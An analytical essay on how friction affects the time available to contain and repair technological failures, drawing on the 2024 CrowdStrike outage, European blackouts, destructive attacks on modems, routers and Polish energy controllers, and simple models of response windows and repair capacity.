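# When friction slows repair more than damage

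## The argument and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024

In writing about technological risk, friction means anything that makes an action take longer, such as distance, manual work, scarce parts, approvals, testing, or coordination between organisations. Businesses mostly see it as a drawback. People who worry about failing technologies often think it also offers some protection, because it gives somebody a chance to notice a fault while the faulty product is being shipped by road or awaiting approval.

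A common argument holds that a technology that goes wrong has to do its damage through physical things and institutions, which are slow, so the harm builds up gradually and people have time to see it, decide what to do and act. The "AI as Normal Technology" position on artificial intelligence relies on a version of this argument. The reply is that the people who respond face the same friction. They too have to travel, find parts, get permission and test their fixes, and friction doesn't necessarily delay the harm longer than the repair. When it delays the repair more, extra friction leaves people with less time to spare.

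The argument needs three more terms, which a burst pipe in a block of flats can illustrate. Propagation is the spread of a failure or attack from where it starts to other machines, organisations or people, as when the water runs from the third floor down to the second and the first. Containment means stopping further propagation, whether or not anyone has repaired the damage already done. Closing the main valve contains the leak, though the ceilings are still wet. Recovery means restoring the damaged things to working order, which here takes plasterers and some weeks. Friction can slow any of these stages. A thick concrete floor slows the water, a locked cellar slows the person looking for the valve, and an insurer who wants to inspect the damage slows the plasterers. Friction can easily be low for propagation and high for recovery, as in a building with thin floors and a slow insurer.

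Sometimes the same source of friction delays both damage and repair. A bad road delays a contaminated batch of flour on its way to a village, which protects the village if the mill discovers the problem before the flour arrives. If the flour arrives first, the same road delays the replacement.

### Seventy-eight minutes

The outage of 19 July 2024 is a useful first test because the company that caused it, CrowdStrike, published times for both containment and recovery. CrowdStrike is an American security firm whose main product, Falcon, installs a program called the sensor on each of a customer's computers to watch for signs of an attack. The firm updates the sensor through two channels. New versions of the code go out in stages, first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers may choose to stay one or two versions behind. New detection rules, which CrowdStrike calls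 Rapid Response Content, were not released in stages in July 2024. Gergely points out in *The biggest-ever global outage* that customers could not hold a rule file back or try it on a few machines first.

CrowdStrike had a reason for not slowing its updates. Attackers change their methods quickly, and a new rule protects nobody while it is in testing. Goldman (2024), in *A risky trade-off made CrowdStrike's outage so devastating*, quotes the security chief of a New York law firm whose suppliers sometimes send several updates within 24 hours. A firm that tested each one could not keep up.

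The faulty file, Channel File 291, held rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition behind these rules, which listed 21 input fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because the rules CrowdStrike released in March and April had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never had to look up the missing one. The twelve automated test cases missed the error because they had the same wildcard.

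One of two new rules released on 19 July required a specific match in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking software passed it because the check also used the definition with 21 fields. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, which meant reading memory it could not use. An ordinary program that does this usually crashes alone, but the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

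CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it with a good version at 05:27. *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (Microsoft, 2024) estimates that the update crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than one per cent of all Windows machines. Over those 78 minutes, that is an average of roughly 109,000 machines a minute.

Customers had almost no chance to intervene at that speed. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gives an hour-by-hour account from ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. CrowdStrike released the file at 12:09 a.m. local time and withdrew it at 1:27. ECU Health's staff received the first reports of crashed machines at 1:30. The executive on call was not told until 3:40, and the technical staff learned the cause from an email at 4:45. Dennis and colleagues regard the late call to the department's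 leaders as a missed opportunity. An earlier call could have helped the repair, but it could not have stopped the file from spreading, which had ended three minutes before anyone at the hospitals reported a problem.

Defenders of friction can fairly cite all this as support. More delay in the rule channel would have meant fewer crashed machines, and CrowdStrike has since added a staged rollout to that channel. Their argument is harder to make for the machines that had already crashed.

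### Repair by hand

Computers that were still running downloaded the corrected file over the network, and their owners may never have noticed a problem. A crashed computer had to start, connect to the network and download the file before the sensor read the faulty one and crashed Windows again, and many could not do this in time. CrowdStrike designed its driver to load very early in start-up so that malicious software could not load first, but this also left crashed computers little time to download the corrected file.

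Some machines did download the fix before crashing again. CrowdStrike advised customers to plug a computer into a wired network before restarting it, since a cable connects considerably sooner than wifi. Microsoft advised customers to restart virtual machines on Azure, its cloud service, as many as 15 times, according to 404 Media's *To Fix CrowdStrike Blue Screen of Death Simply Reboot 15 Straight Times*.

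When restarting failed, somebody normally had to go to the machine and follow the twelve steps in Microsoft's *KB5042421*. The user holds down the power button for ten seconds, turns the computer back on, and works through several menus to reach safe mode, which runs Windows without most added software. The user then opens a command window, goes to the CrowdStrike folder, deletes the file whose name begins with C-00000291, and restarts. A technician could do this easily, but most office workers could not do it without help. Staff at the law firm had to walk to each computer, whereas its security chief told Goldman that a supplier's fix for a bad update would normally go out to thousands of computers within the same day.

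Gergely mentions an administrator with 2,000 laptops to repair, ideally over one weekend. Finishing in 48 hours would mean repairing a laptop about every minute and a half, day and night.

Disk encryption slowed the repair. BitLocker, a Windows feature, encrypts a drive so that someone who steals the computer cannot read its contents. Starting a protected machine in safe mode can require its recovery key, a 48-digit number unique to that machine, and without the key a technician is locked out just as a thief would be. Microsoft told users to sign in to their work account on a phone, look up the key and type it into the computer. This worked if the organisation had stored its keys in Microsoft's cloud and the user had a working phone and password.

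Other organisations kept the keys on their own servers, some of which had also crashed in the outage. Their staff had to restore the key server or find another copy of the keys before they could follow the ordinary procedure on the locked machines. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* also reports that the outage had left some customers unable to reach their keys. On 20 July CrowdStrike published a way to enter safe mode without a key. The method, which the company labelled experimental, involved first changing a storage setting on each machine. Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick and deleted the faulty file automatically, but someone still had to carry the stick to every computer, and Microsoft warned that the tool might also prompt for a recovery key.

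BitLocker was working as designed, so blaming encryption itself would be too simple. According to Miller (2024), in *BitLocker Recovery Issues Revealed During CrowdStrike Outage*, the expensive hands-on repairs fell on organisations that had not planned for BitLocker recovery. A protection against theft became an obstacle to repair when the keys were hard to get at, and the outage itself was one reason for that.

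### How long recovery took

Most of the machines that crashed at ECU Health came back after a restart once the good file was available, although accounts from the first few days tend to say that staff had to repair every crashed machine by hand. Dennis and colleagues count 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices, and 729 of the crashed machines, about 8 per cent, needed hands-on work. Servers that load a fresh standard copy of their software at every start also recovered with a restart, while servers that keep their state had to be repaired in safe mode. ECU Health had most devices working within 24 hours. This is one hospital group with technicians close to the machines, and a company whose staff had taken their laptops home could easily have done worse.

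Outside measurements also show that recovery began quickly but took days in some cases. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used data from a ransomware-detection project that had been scanning the internet addresses of American hospitals every few hours, which provided a baseline from before the crash. The paper reports disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data. Of the outages timed by scanning address ranges, 58.1 per cent ended within six hours and 7.8 per cent lasted more than 48. The method detects only services that face the internet, and it does not show whether a hospital had found a way to work without them.

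CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, three days after the crash. On 23 July it added the faulty file to a list of known-bad files in its cloud, which allowed some crashing machines with a strong network connection to recover without anyone having to visit them. (Customers on its two government clouds had to ask for this.) CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) puts the worldwide share of Windows sensors online at more than 97 per cent on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July, relative to the level before the update. Recovery to about 99 per cent took more than ten days, around 200 times as long as the 78 minutes needed for containment.

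These percentages overstate the recovery of the crashed machines because they compare all Windows sensors with the number online before the update, including sensors on the many machines that never crashed. If, for illustration, the update had crashed a third of them, an overall shortfall of 3 per cent on 24 July would mean that 9 per cent of the crashed machines were still down. CrowdStrike also says that the count normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, which a spokesperson attributed in Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything* to such things as people turning their computers off. At 99 per cent, then, the count can no longer distinguish machines that are still broken from machines that are switched off.

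An online sensor also means only that a computer is running and connected. The sensor count doesn't measure whether the airline or hospital that owns the computer has caught up on its missed work.

### The machines that escaped

Computers that did not connect between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC never received the bad file. Those hours were the middle of the working day in much of Asia and Australia, early morning in Europe and around midnight on the east coast of the United States, so many office computers in Europe and America were presumably off. Machines were also safe if their owners had been slow to upgrade and still ran a sensor older than version 7.11, which CrowdStrike had released in February.

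The timing helped ECU Health in another way. Few people were using its electronic patient records at midnight, so only some of the servers that deliver them were in use when the file arrived. The rest did not meet the conditions for the crash, and the records stayed available throughout, although many ward workstations could not reach them.

All of this friction slowed the harm, which fits the original argument. It limited the damage because CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file quickly. A laptop that connected at 05:20 could receive the faulty file, but one that connected at 05:30 received the corrected version. If the company had not found the fault until the start of the American working day, many of the machines that had been off overnight would have crashed when their owners started work.

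## When friction lengthens the response window and when it shortens it

Office laptops that were off in the early hours of 19 July 2024 escaped CrowdStrike's faulty update because the company corrected it before they connected. The outcome of other failures also depends on whether the delay before exposure is longer than the time taken to respond.

Call the deadline T. It is the time from the start of a failure until people can no longer prevent serious harm. The response time, R, runs from the same moment and covers detecting the failure, deciding what to do and carrying it out. The effective response window, W, is the time to spare:

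W = T − R

If W is negative, the response comes too late.

Fire engineers have used a comparison like this for decades. Cooper (1981), in *Estimating Safe Available Egress Time From Fires*, a US National Bureau of Standards report, estimates how long people have between the alarm and the moment a room becomes hazardous. A room becomes hazardous when the layer of hot smoke under the ceiling sinks to about a metre above the floor or gets dangerously hot. The occupants are safe if they can get out within that time. Cooper measures from the alarm instead of from ignition, but this shortens the time available and the time needed by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

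The 2003 Italian blackout shows how hard T and R can be to determine, even afterwards. At 03:01 on 28 September, a high-voltage line in Switzerland arced to a tree and tripped. Its load moved to other lines and overloaded one nearby. According to the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by the UCTE, an association of European grid operators, the second line could bear the overload for about 15 minutes. The Swiss control centre phoned Rome after ten minutes to ask for a cut in Italy's imports, and the Italian operators took another ten to make it. T was therefore about 15 minutes, R was 20, and W was about −5.

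The second line held until 03:25, four minutes after the cut took effect, but the cut was too small. The Swiss had asked for 300 megawatts, while the pumps at Italy's storage plants were drawing about 3,500. The investigators considered shutting down those pumps the right response. R runs until an adequate remedy is in place, and nobody even requested one that night. The operators also didn't know about the 15-minute limit.

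### Friction on both sides

Suppose friction multiplies the deadline by a and the response time by b. The new window is

W = aT − bR

and it is longer than the old one exactly when

(a − 1)T > (b − 1)R

The left side is the number of hours friction adds to the deadline, and the right side is the number it adds to the response. A closed fire door holds smoke back for minutes but delays a person leaving the building by only a second or two, so a is large and b is close to 1. Locking the door and taking away the key holds the smoke back no better, but b may then be very large.

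The table starts from an invented case with a deadline of 10 hours and a response time of 6.

| Friction | Deadline (hours) | Response time (hours) | Window (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| a = 3, b = 2 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| a = 1, b = 3 | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| a = 2, b = 2.5 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| a = 3, b = 3 | 30 | 18 | 12 |

With a = 2 and b = 2.5, friction slows the response by a larger factor than the harm, yet people still gain an hour. This can happen because the deadline was already longer than the response time, so the same percentage increase adds more hours to the deadline. The response stays in time as long as b/a is smaller than T/R, about 1.67 here. If people had time to spare before friction was added, its defenders therefore don't need to show that it slows the harm by a larger percentage than the response.

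When a and b are equal, the new window is a times the old one, so its sign can't change. If the deadline is 10 hours away and the response takes 6, threefold friction turns a margin of 4 hours into a margin of 12. If the deadline is 6 hours away and the response takes 10, the same friction turns a shortfall of 4 hours into a shortfall of 12. Someone who argues that people will have time to react because the world is slow for everybody is assuming that they would have been in time without the friction.

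The model treats T and R as separate quantities, but friction that slows the harm can also lengthen the time it takes to detect it, which is part of R. A pipe that drips inside a wall does its damage more slowly than one that bursts, but the owner may not notice the drip for months.

### Clocks that friction does not slow

Equal friction is neutral only if it slows everything that could set the deadline. A backup battery drains at the same rate however bad the roads are. Patients go on using a hospital's stock of insulin, and wages fall due at the end of the month. If a reserve of this kind lasts D hours, the deadline is whichever comes first, the spreading harm or the end of the reserve:

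W = min(aT, D) − bR

Suppose again that the harm takes 10 hours to spread and the response takes 6, but there is also a battery that lasts 12 hours. Without friction, the battery makes no difference because the harm arrives before it runs out, and people have 4 hours to spare. If friction slows the spread and the response equally, by a factor of three, the harm would take 30 hours to arrive. But the battery still runs out after 12 hours and the response now takes 18, so people are 6 hours late.

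Something close to this happened to the mobile networks of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, when the electricity grid of both countries collapsed in about 90 seconds. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation's summary of the official investigation. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that observers considered this a masterstroke for an outage of this size, but it was still too slow to keep many phone masts running. TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience* reports that small sites in Spain began to fail within 30 minutes, and larger ones followed as their batteries, which last four to six hours, ran down.

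Portugal's operators all depended on the same grid restart, so differences between their outages are some evidence of how much their backup batteries helped. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used background signal readings from phones to measure the share of subscribers with no service. On Vodafone's network it reached almost 70 per cent at 19:30, eight hours into the blackout, and began to fall about half an hour later as power returned. On MEO's network, which had deeper and more widespread batteries, it peaked at just over 16 per cent. The operators could not bring the grid back sooner, but they made their batteries last longer by switching off 5G equipment, which uses two to three times as much power as older radios.

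*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a system the researchers built with Ford. A supplier's time-to-recover, which corresponds to R, is how long it needs to return to full function after a disruption. Time-to-survive, which corresponds to T with the outside clock already included, is the longest the whole system can run without loss of performance while that supplier is down. The model calculates time-to-survive by removing the supplier, letting the rest of the chain use its stocks and alternative sources as well as possible, and working out when production has to fall.

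Many of Ford's suppliers had a time-to-survive of less than a week. Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may also be optimistic about how fast they can recover. An error in the stated recovery time hardly matters if the system could survive far longer than that, but Ford needs to question the supplier closely if the system could survive only briefly. Of 4,534 sites in one analysis, 2,773 could have failed without reducing Ford's sales, while 408 would have had a very large effect. Some of the largest exposures came from suppliers of parts on which Ford spent little, so a manager who watched only the expensive components would have missed them.

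In February 2020 Simchi-Levi and a colleague used these measures to predict when factories in Europe and the United States would run out of parts from regions that the coronavirus had closed. According to Purdue's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), they predicted mid-March, and reports of slowdowns and shutdowns came in during the week of 16 March. Those reports are weaker evidence for the prediction than they seem, because by then plants were also closing to protect their own workers.

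The Ford model counts goods in transit as part of the stock. Transit time is a neutral kind of friction. Suppose a factory stops for 20 days and its parts travel by sea for 30. Deliveries continue until day 30 and resume on day 50. If the voyage took 10 days, deliveries would stop on day 10 and resume on day 30, so the gap would still be 20 days. A longer voyage gives the buyer more warning, but that helps only if there is a closer supplier.

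A shortage of cash can also set the deadline. In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the British car maker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks from 1 September. After meeting the company's suppliers, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, warned the finance minister on 25 September that small firms might have a week of cash left at best and that larger ones could be in serious trouble within a fortnight (Business and Trade Committee, *Letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer*, 2025, quoted in Newsio, 2025). On those figures, the weakest suppliers would have run out of money by 2 October, a few days before production restarted around 6 October, and would have waited longer still to be paid for new orders. The BBC's *More government help might be needed for JLR, says MP* reports that the government backed a £1.5 billion loan to the car maker. Money that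 reaches the suppliers lengthens D, though it doesn't repair the computers.

### How repair capacity sets a limit

R also depends on how many things are broken. Suppose a fault has disabled 10,000 machines and 50 technicians can each repair one in 15 minutes. Their repair capacity, C, is 200 machines an hour, so they finish after 50 hours of continuous work. If each repair takes another 15 minutes, perhaps because the technician has to look up a recovery key, C falls to 100 and the job takes 100 hours, even though the fault has spread no faster or further. With one eight-hour shift a day, the job takes more than twelve working days instead of about six.

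That queue at least doesn't grow, because a bad update stops arriving once its maker withdraws it. A computer worm or an infectious disease keeps adding to the queue while people work through it. If each affected machine infects g others per hour, then N affected machines produce gN new cases an hour, and the technicians remove C. The number falls only if gN is less than C, which means that containment by repair works only while

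N < C/g

With C at 200 and g at 0.1, the limit is 2,000 machines. An outbreak of 1,500 produces about 150 new cases in the next hour and loses 200 to repair, so it shrinks. An outbreak of 2,500 produces about 250 and gets away, faster each hour. The extra 15 minutes per repair would lower the limit to 1,000, and the same 50 technicians would lose control of the outbreak of 1,500 that they had been containing. (The formula assumes that repaired machines stay immune and that there are plenty of uninfected ones left.)

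If friction divides g by a and C by b, the limit becomes a/b times what it was. Equal friction (a = b) leaves the limit unchanged, as it did the sign of W.

The limit also sets the deadline for starting repairs. An outbreak that starts with 10 machines and grows at this rate reaches 2,000 after about 53 hours, so a team that can repair 200 an hour has to start by then. A team that can repair only 100 an hour has to start within 46 hours, when the outbreak reaches 1,000. Halving the repair rate therefore shortens the deadline by about seven hours. With N₀ machines infected at the start, the deadline is T = (1/g) ln(C/(gN₀)), so friction on the response can shorten T as well as lengthen R.

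Epidemiologists found the same kind of limit in contact tracing, where health officials telephone people who have met an infected person and ask them to isolate. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, simulated a country like Germany in which 4,000 unnoticed infections arrive, most of them within a week, as might happen when holidaymakers return. The epidemic stayed under control when the tracing system could handle 718 observed cases a day, but not when it could handle only 470. Once officials fall behind, the delay before they reach a contact eventually exceeds four days, roughly the time from one infection to the next, so the call comes too late to help.

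Close to the limit, small differences in how fast a disease spreads can have very large effects. In *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021) modelled about ten million people with 1,000 tests a day. They varied the basic reproduction number, the number of people one infected person would infect without countermeasures. When it was just below 2.5, testing and quarantine stopped the outbreak early. When it was slightly higher, demand for tests eventually exceeded supply, people infected others while they waited, and about half the population caught the disease. Without testing, the size of the epidemic grew gradually with the reproduction number.

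The sharpness of the limit depends on the model. *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities*, a later simulation study, found that the self-accelerating effect of an overloaded system was only moderate, though far from negligible. C/g is an extreme case because it comes from a model in which only repair slows the spread and repair capacity is fixed. In a real epidemic, people also stay at home when they are frightened, and governments hire more tracers.

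These models contain a good argument for some kinds of friction. *Inflow restrictions can prevent epidemics when contact tracing efforts are effective* considers travel restrictions, which slow the arrival of infected people without slowing contact tracing. In the terms used here, a rises and b stays at 1. The restrictions matter when tracing works but can be overloaded, because they make an overload less likely. If tracing doesn't work, they only postpone the epidemic, and if it works and has unlimited capacity, they are unnecessary.

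### Smaller failures that cost more

The total loss depends on how many machines fail and how long they stay down. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed a measure for earthquakes that accounts for both the size of the failure and its duration. It uses a graph of a community's level of service over time, as a percentage of normal. The line drops when the earthquake strikes and climbs back as people make repairs. The area between the line and 100 per cent is the total loss. Engineers call this area the resilience triangle because it is roughly triangular. Its depth is the size of the initial failure and its length is the duration of the recovery. If the recovery is steady, the area is half of depth times duration.

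When technicians repair the 10,000 machines in 50 hours, the loss is half of 10,000 times 50, or 250,000 machine-hours. If friction slows distribution so that only 6,000 machines receive the fault before its maker withdraws it, but also lengthens each repair to an hour, the 50 technicians need 120 hours. The loss is then 360,000 machine-hours, which is 44 per cent more than before, even though 40 per cent fewer machines failed.

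The general formula gives some support to the case for friction. With a fixed team, the duration is N/C, so the loss is N²/(2C). The loss grows with the square of the number of machines affected because each extra broken machine deepens the failure and lengthens the queue. If friction halves the number of machines that fail, that offsets repairs taking four times as long.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows that a failure with one direct victim can cause a very large loss if it lasts a long time. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that classifies such events, put the damage at £1.9 billion, the most of any cyber event in the country's history. *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history* (2025) reports that the centre estimated the shutdown affected 5,000 businesses and that full recovery would not come before January 2026.

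### Whether slow recovery is only a cost

Someone who thinks that friction gives people time could accept this arithmetic but object that it is about recovery, not the response window, which is the time people have to prevent harm. Once people have contained a failure, there is no harm left to prevent, so a recovery of 100 hours is worse than one of 50 but doesn't shorten the window.

A delay in repair should not count as a missed deadline if the damage stops growing at containment. If a bad update breaks the spare laptops in a company's storeroom, the company is no worse off on the tenth day than on the first. It will have to pay for the repairs, but it can do so whenever it likes. Counting the delay as a missed deadline would make friction look more dangerous than it is.

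In other failures the harm keeps growing while people wait for the repair. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers could lose money without having a single infected computer. The Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of 84 West Midlands firms surveyed said they had felt a negative effect, and 44 per cent called it significant. The survey was quick, and firms in trouble may have been readier to answer it. Still, a supplier that goes bankrupt in the fourth week doesn't come back when the production line restarts in the sixth, so the repair has to come before the supplier runs out of money.

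Reserves can run out during the recovery too. The Iberian blackout finished spreading after about 90 seconds, when almost everyone in mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power, but the number of people without a phone signal kept rising for hours. In Kehoe's data, the disruption in Portugal peaked six to eight hours after the power failed, when more than a third of mobile users had no service and so couldn't call an ambulance from their own phones. Johnson describes the same problem in Italy in 2003, when the mobile network began to fail as its transceivers lost power.

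A slow repair also leaves more time for a second failure. European grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the system to be able to survive the loss of any single component. After the first Swiss line tripped in 2003, the operators had to restore that ability. Several automatic attempts to reconnect the line failed, and so did a manual one at 03:08. The heavy load on the remaining lines had caused too large an electrical mismatch between the line's two ends, so a protective device blocked the connection. When a second line tripped at 03:25, Italy lost its remaining links to the European grid within about 12 seconds, and its own grid collapsed two and a half minutes later. Sicily did not have full power again until 21:40.

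Suppose that a second failure has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any given hour. The chance that it occurs before the first repair is finished is about 39 per cent if the repair takes 50 hours and about 63 per cent if it takes 100. The Italian case was worse, because the loss of the first line overloaded the second.

The objection therefore holds for the window in which people can contain a failure, but a long recovery can have other windows, each with its own T and R. Friction that did not hinder containment may still use up the time available for the rest of the recovery.

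How friction divides between the two sides depends a good deal on how the harm and the repair travel. Physical spread isn't always slow, as the 12 seconds in Italy show, and a repair that normally travels over a network becomes physical if the failure cuts the machine off. With those exceptions, the usual pattern is this:

| | Repair by digital means | Repair by physical means |
|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads by digital means | Little friction on either side. T and R are both short, and noticing the fault takes up much of R. Example: a bad update on computers that can still download the corrected version. | a is close to 1 and b is large, so friction shortens the window. Example: the same update on crashed computers that a technician has to visit. |
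| Harm spreads by physical means | a is large and b is close to 1, so friction lengthens the window. Example: new cars with faulty software, still on their way to buyers, which the maker can correct by radio. | Friction acts on both sides. The result depends on a, b and any reserves that run down in the meantime. Example: an epidemic that officials try to contain by tracing contacts one at a time. |

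## Repairs that need people on site or replacement parts

Engineers can manage most equipment remotely only while its own software works. A satellite modem in a farmhouse receives updates over the satellite link, which it needs working software to use. A controller in an unmanned electricity substation takes commands through a program in its own memory, and an engineer can correct almost any fault remotely while that program runs. If an attacker erases the software on either device, engineers can't send a fix, and somebody has to visit the device or replace it.

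The attacker can send one command to all the devices at once, because they still work when the attack begins. Disabling 50,000 modems therefore takes hardly longer than disabling 50, but the repair queue is a thousand times as long. The computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed were easier to repair on site than modems, because they had keyboards and many were in offices with somebody nearby.

### Modems and routers

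KA-SAT, a satellite owned by the American company Viasat, provides broadband to homes and businesses in Europe. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyber attack knocked tens of thousands of customers' modems offline. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff connect to an internal network from outside. From there they reached the part of the network that manages the modems and sent ordinary management commands to a large number of them at once. The commands overwrote data in each modem's memory that the modem needed to join the network.

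The first sign of trouble came at about 03:02 UTC, when modems in Ukraine began to flood the network with malicious traffic. Engineers worked to force those modems offline, but others took their place. The number of connected modems was already falling slowly when, at about 04:15, they began to drop off in large numbers across much of Europe, which continued for about 45 minutes. The engineers had known for more than an hour before these mass disconnections that the network was under attack, but the attack they could see was the flood of traffic, and noticing it early did not save the modems.

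Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours. It repaired some modems over the air and decided that replacing the others was most efficient, even though a factory reset would fully restore them. Most of the modems had gone offline within 45 minutes. By 30 March, 34 days later, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, fewer than 900 a day, and was still supplying more. It shipped them to distributors, because it sells wholesale and doesn't usually deal with users. The distributors then had to work out which customers needed one, so the number of modems shipped is somewhat higher than the number of customers those modems had brought back online.

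Between 25 and 27 October 2023, home routers used by customers of one American internet provider stopped working, and a factory reset did not fix them. The routers showed a steady red light, and the provider's call centre told customers that they needed a new unit. The network company Lumen (2024) investigated and concluded that someone had deliberately corrupted the routers' firmware, the built-in software that a device needs to start. Its researchers identified the malicious program that controlled the routers but never recovered the part that destroyed them.

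Many accounts still give the number of dead routers as 600,000, but Lumen revised its report a week after publishing it and now gives only "hundreds of thousands". About 49 per cent of the provider's devices had vanished from internet scans, though some may have done so because the provider took measures to limit the damage. Lumen now considers ActionTec routers the main devices affected, and about 179,000 internet addresses with an ActionTec device disappeared. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed*, which identifies the provider as Windstream, cites an earlier scan that had found 230,000 ActionTec devices there. The safest estimate seems to be roughly 180,000 to 230,000 dead ActionTec routers.

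How long the repair took is harder to establish, since Windstream declined to comment. Slashdot's *Mystery Malware Destroys 600,000 Routers From a Single ISP During 72-hour Span*, which summarizes an Ars Technica article, reports that customers were offline for several days and that the company sent replacement routers. Several days may have been typical, and the last customers to be reconnected could have waited much longer. Much of Windstream's territory is rural, and Lumen points out that isolated places recover more slowly from supply problems and that residents there may have lost access to emergency services.

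If a provider posts replacement routers instead of sending technicians, each household plugs in its own, so 180,000 households can do the work on the same evening. The stock of spare routers and the speed of delivery then limit the repair. A provider that could send out 10,000 routers a day would still need 18 days, and few companies keep spares for a large share of their customers.

### Polish substations in a snowstorm

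On 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's national computer emergency team, describes the damage in detail. Each farm feeds the grid through a substation where normally nobody works, so someone has to travel there to install a new controller. The company that runs the local grid monitors and controls the substation through a remote terminal unit, a small industrial computer.

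At most of the farms, the attackers logged in to this unit with its default password and uploaded a version of its firmware with 240 bytes of nonsense inserted where the program starts. The unit then crashed, restarted and crashed again. At farms with another make of controller, they deleted all the files. They worked through the devices at each site in order of network address, and appear to have automated at least part of the process.

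The attackers also made the repair harder, and CERT Polska concludes that they did so to delay recovery. Every affected farm had serial device servers, small boxes that connect older equipment to a modern network. The attackers reset these boxes, changed their passwords and gave them the address 127.0.0.1, which every computer uses to refer to itself, so that nobody could reach them over the network. An attacker who controls a device can therefore add to the friction that slows repair, with little effort.

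CERT Polska's account of the attack gives no repair time for the farms. In SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*, Phil Tonkin of Dragos, a security firm that helped with the response, said that there was now a process for repairing the terminal units, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field. In an alert that appears in Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, the American cybersecurity agency CISA says that operators should install updates that let a device check its firmware before accepting it, and that those who can't do so yet should plan for devices that stop working altogether.

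None of this stopped the farms from producing electricity. According to SecurityWeek, most industrial devices stay in their last known state when they lose their connection. The turbines therefore kept turning, although the grid company could not monitor or control them. Unlike the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, this one caused no power cuts. CERT Polska says Poland's power system would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. The attack on KA-SAT had a similar side effect in Germany, where 5,800 Enercon wind turbines used the satellite. The Record's *Viasat hack was two incidents and resulted in sanctions* says the turbines malfunctioned, but heise online says more specifically that the attack affected their remote control.

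The number of destroyed controllers is a poor guide to how long repairs can take before serious harm occurs, and in Poland that deadline may never have arrived. The grid company had lost a means of dealing with the next problem, such as a need to reduce a farm's output quickly, but no such problem is on record. The attack shows that attackers can disable equipment at dozens of sites in a day and leave some of it impossible to repair on site, but it does not show that slow physical repair leads to disaster.

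The same attackers also shut down part of a heat and power plant that serves about 50,000 residents, but staff there repaired it quickly. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reports that at around 7 a.m. the attackers stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system went down. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, although the attackers remained in the network until after 10. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the control programs from backups. The outage was short and no customer lost heat.

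The plant had usable backups and, unlike the unmanned substations, people on site. Even so, the staff could not revive one controller, which the attackers had used to get in and then damaged so that it could not start. The factory resets made the repair quick but erased the controllers' logs. Maintenance was under way that day, and the plant at first blamed the failure on a contractor's mistake. Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Preserving the evidence first would have helped them but prolonged the outage in freezing weather.

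### How Maersk rebuilt its network

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, is usually said to have recovered from the NotPetya attack in ten days. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through a compromised software update, ran through Maersk's network on 27 June 2017. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* reports that it infected more than 60,000 PCs in offices, ports and ships across more than 120 countries. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told an audience at Davos the following January that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Supply Chain Dive reports that he said such a job would normally take at least six months.

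Deloitte, which sent more than 130 people to help, gives a longer time of five weeks for rebuilding Maersk's core systems, including more than 60,000 laptops and an upgrade to Windows 10. The two figures probably describe different stages, with enough machines to run the business after ten days and the whole job finished after five weeks. Maersk set up 4,500 PCs a day by the chairman's figures and about 1,700 by Deloitte's. Both the chairman and Deloitte had a reason to make the recovery sound impressive, but even five weeks is about a fifth of six months, so the main point still holds.

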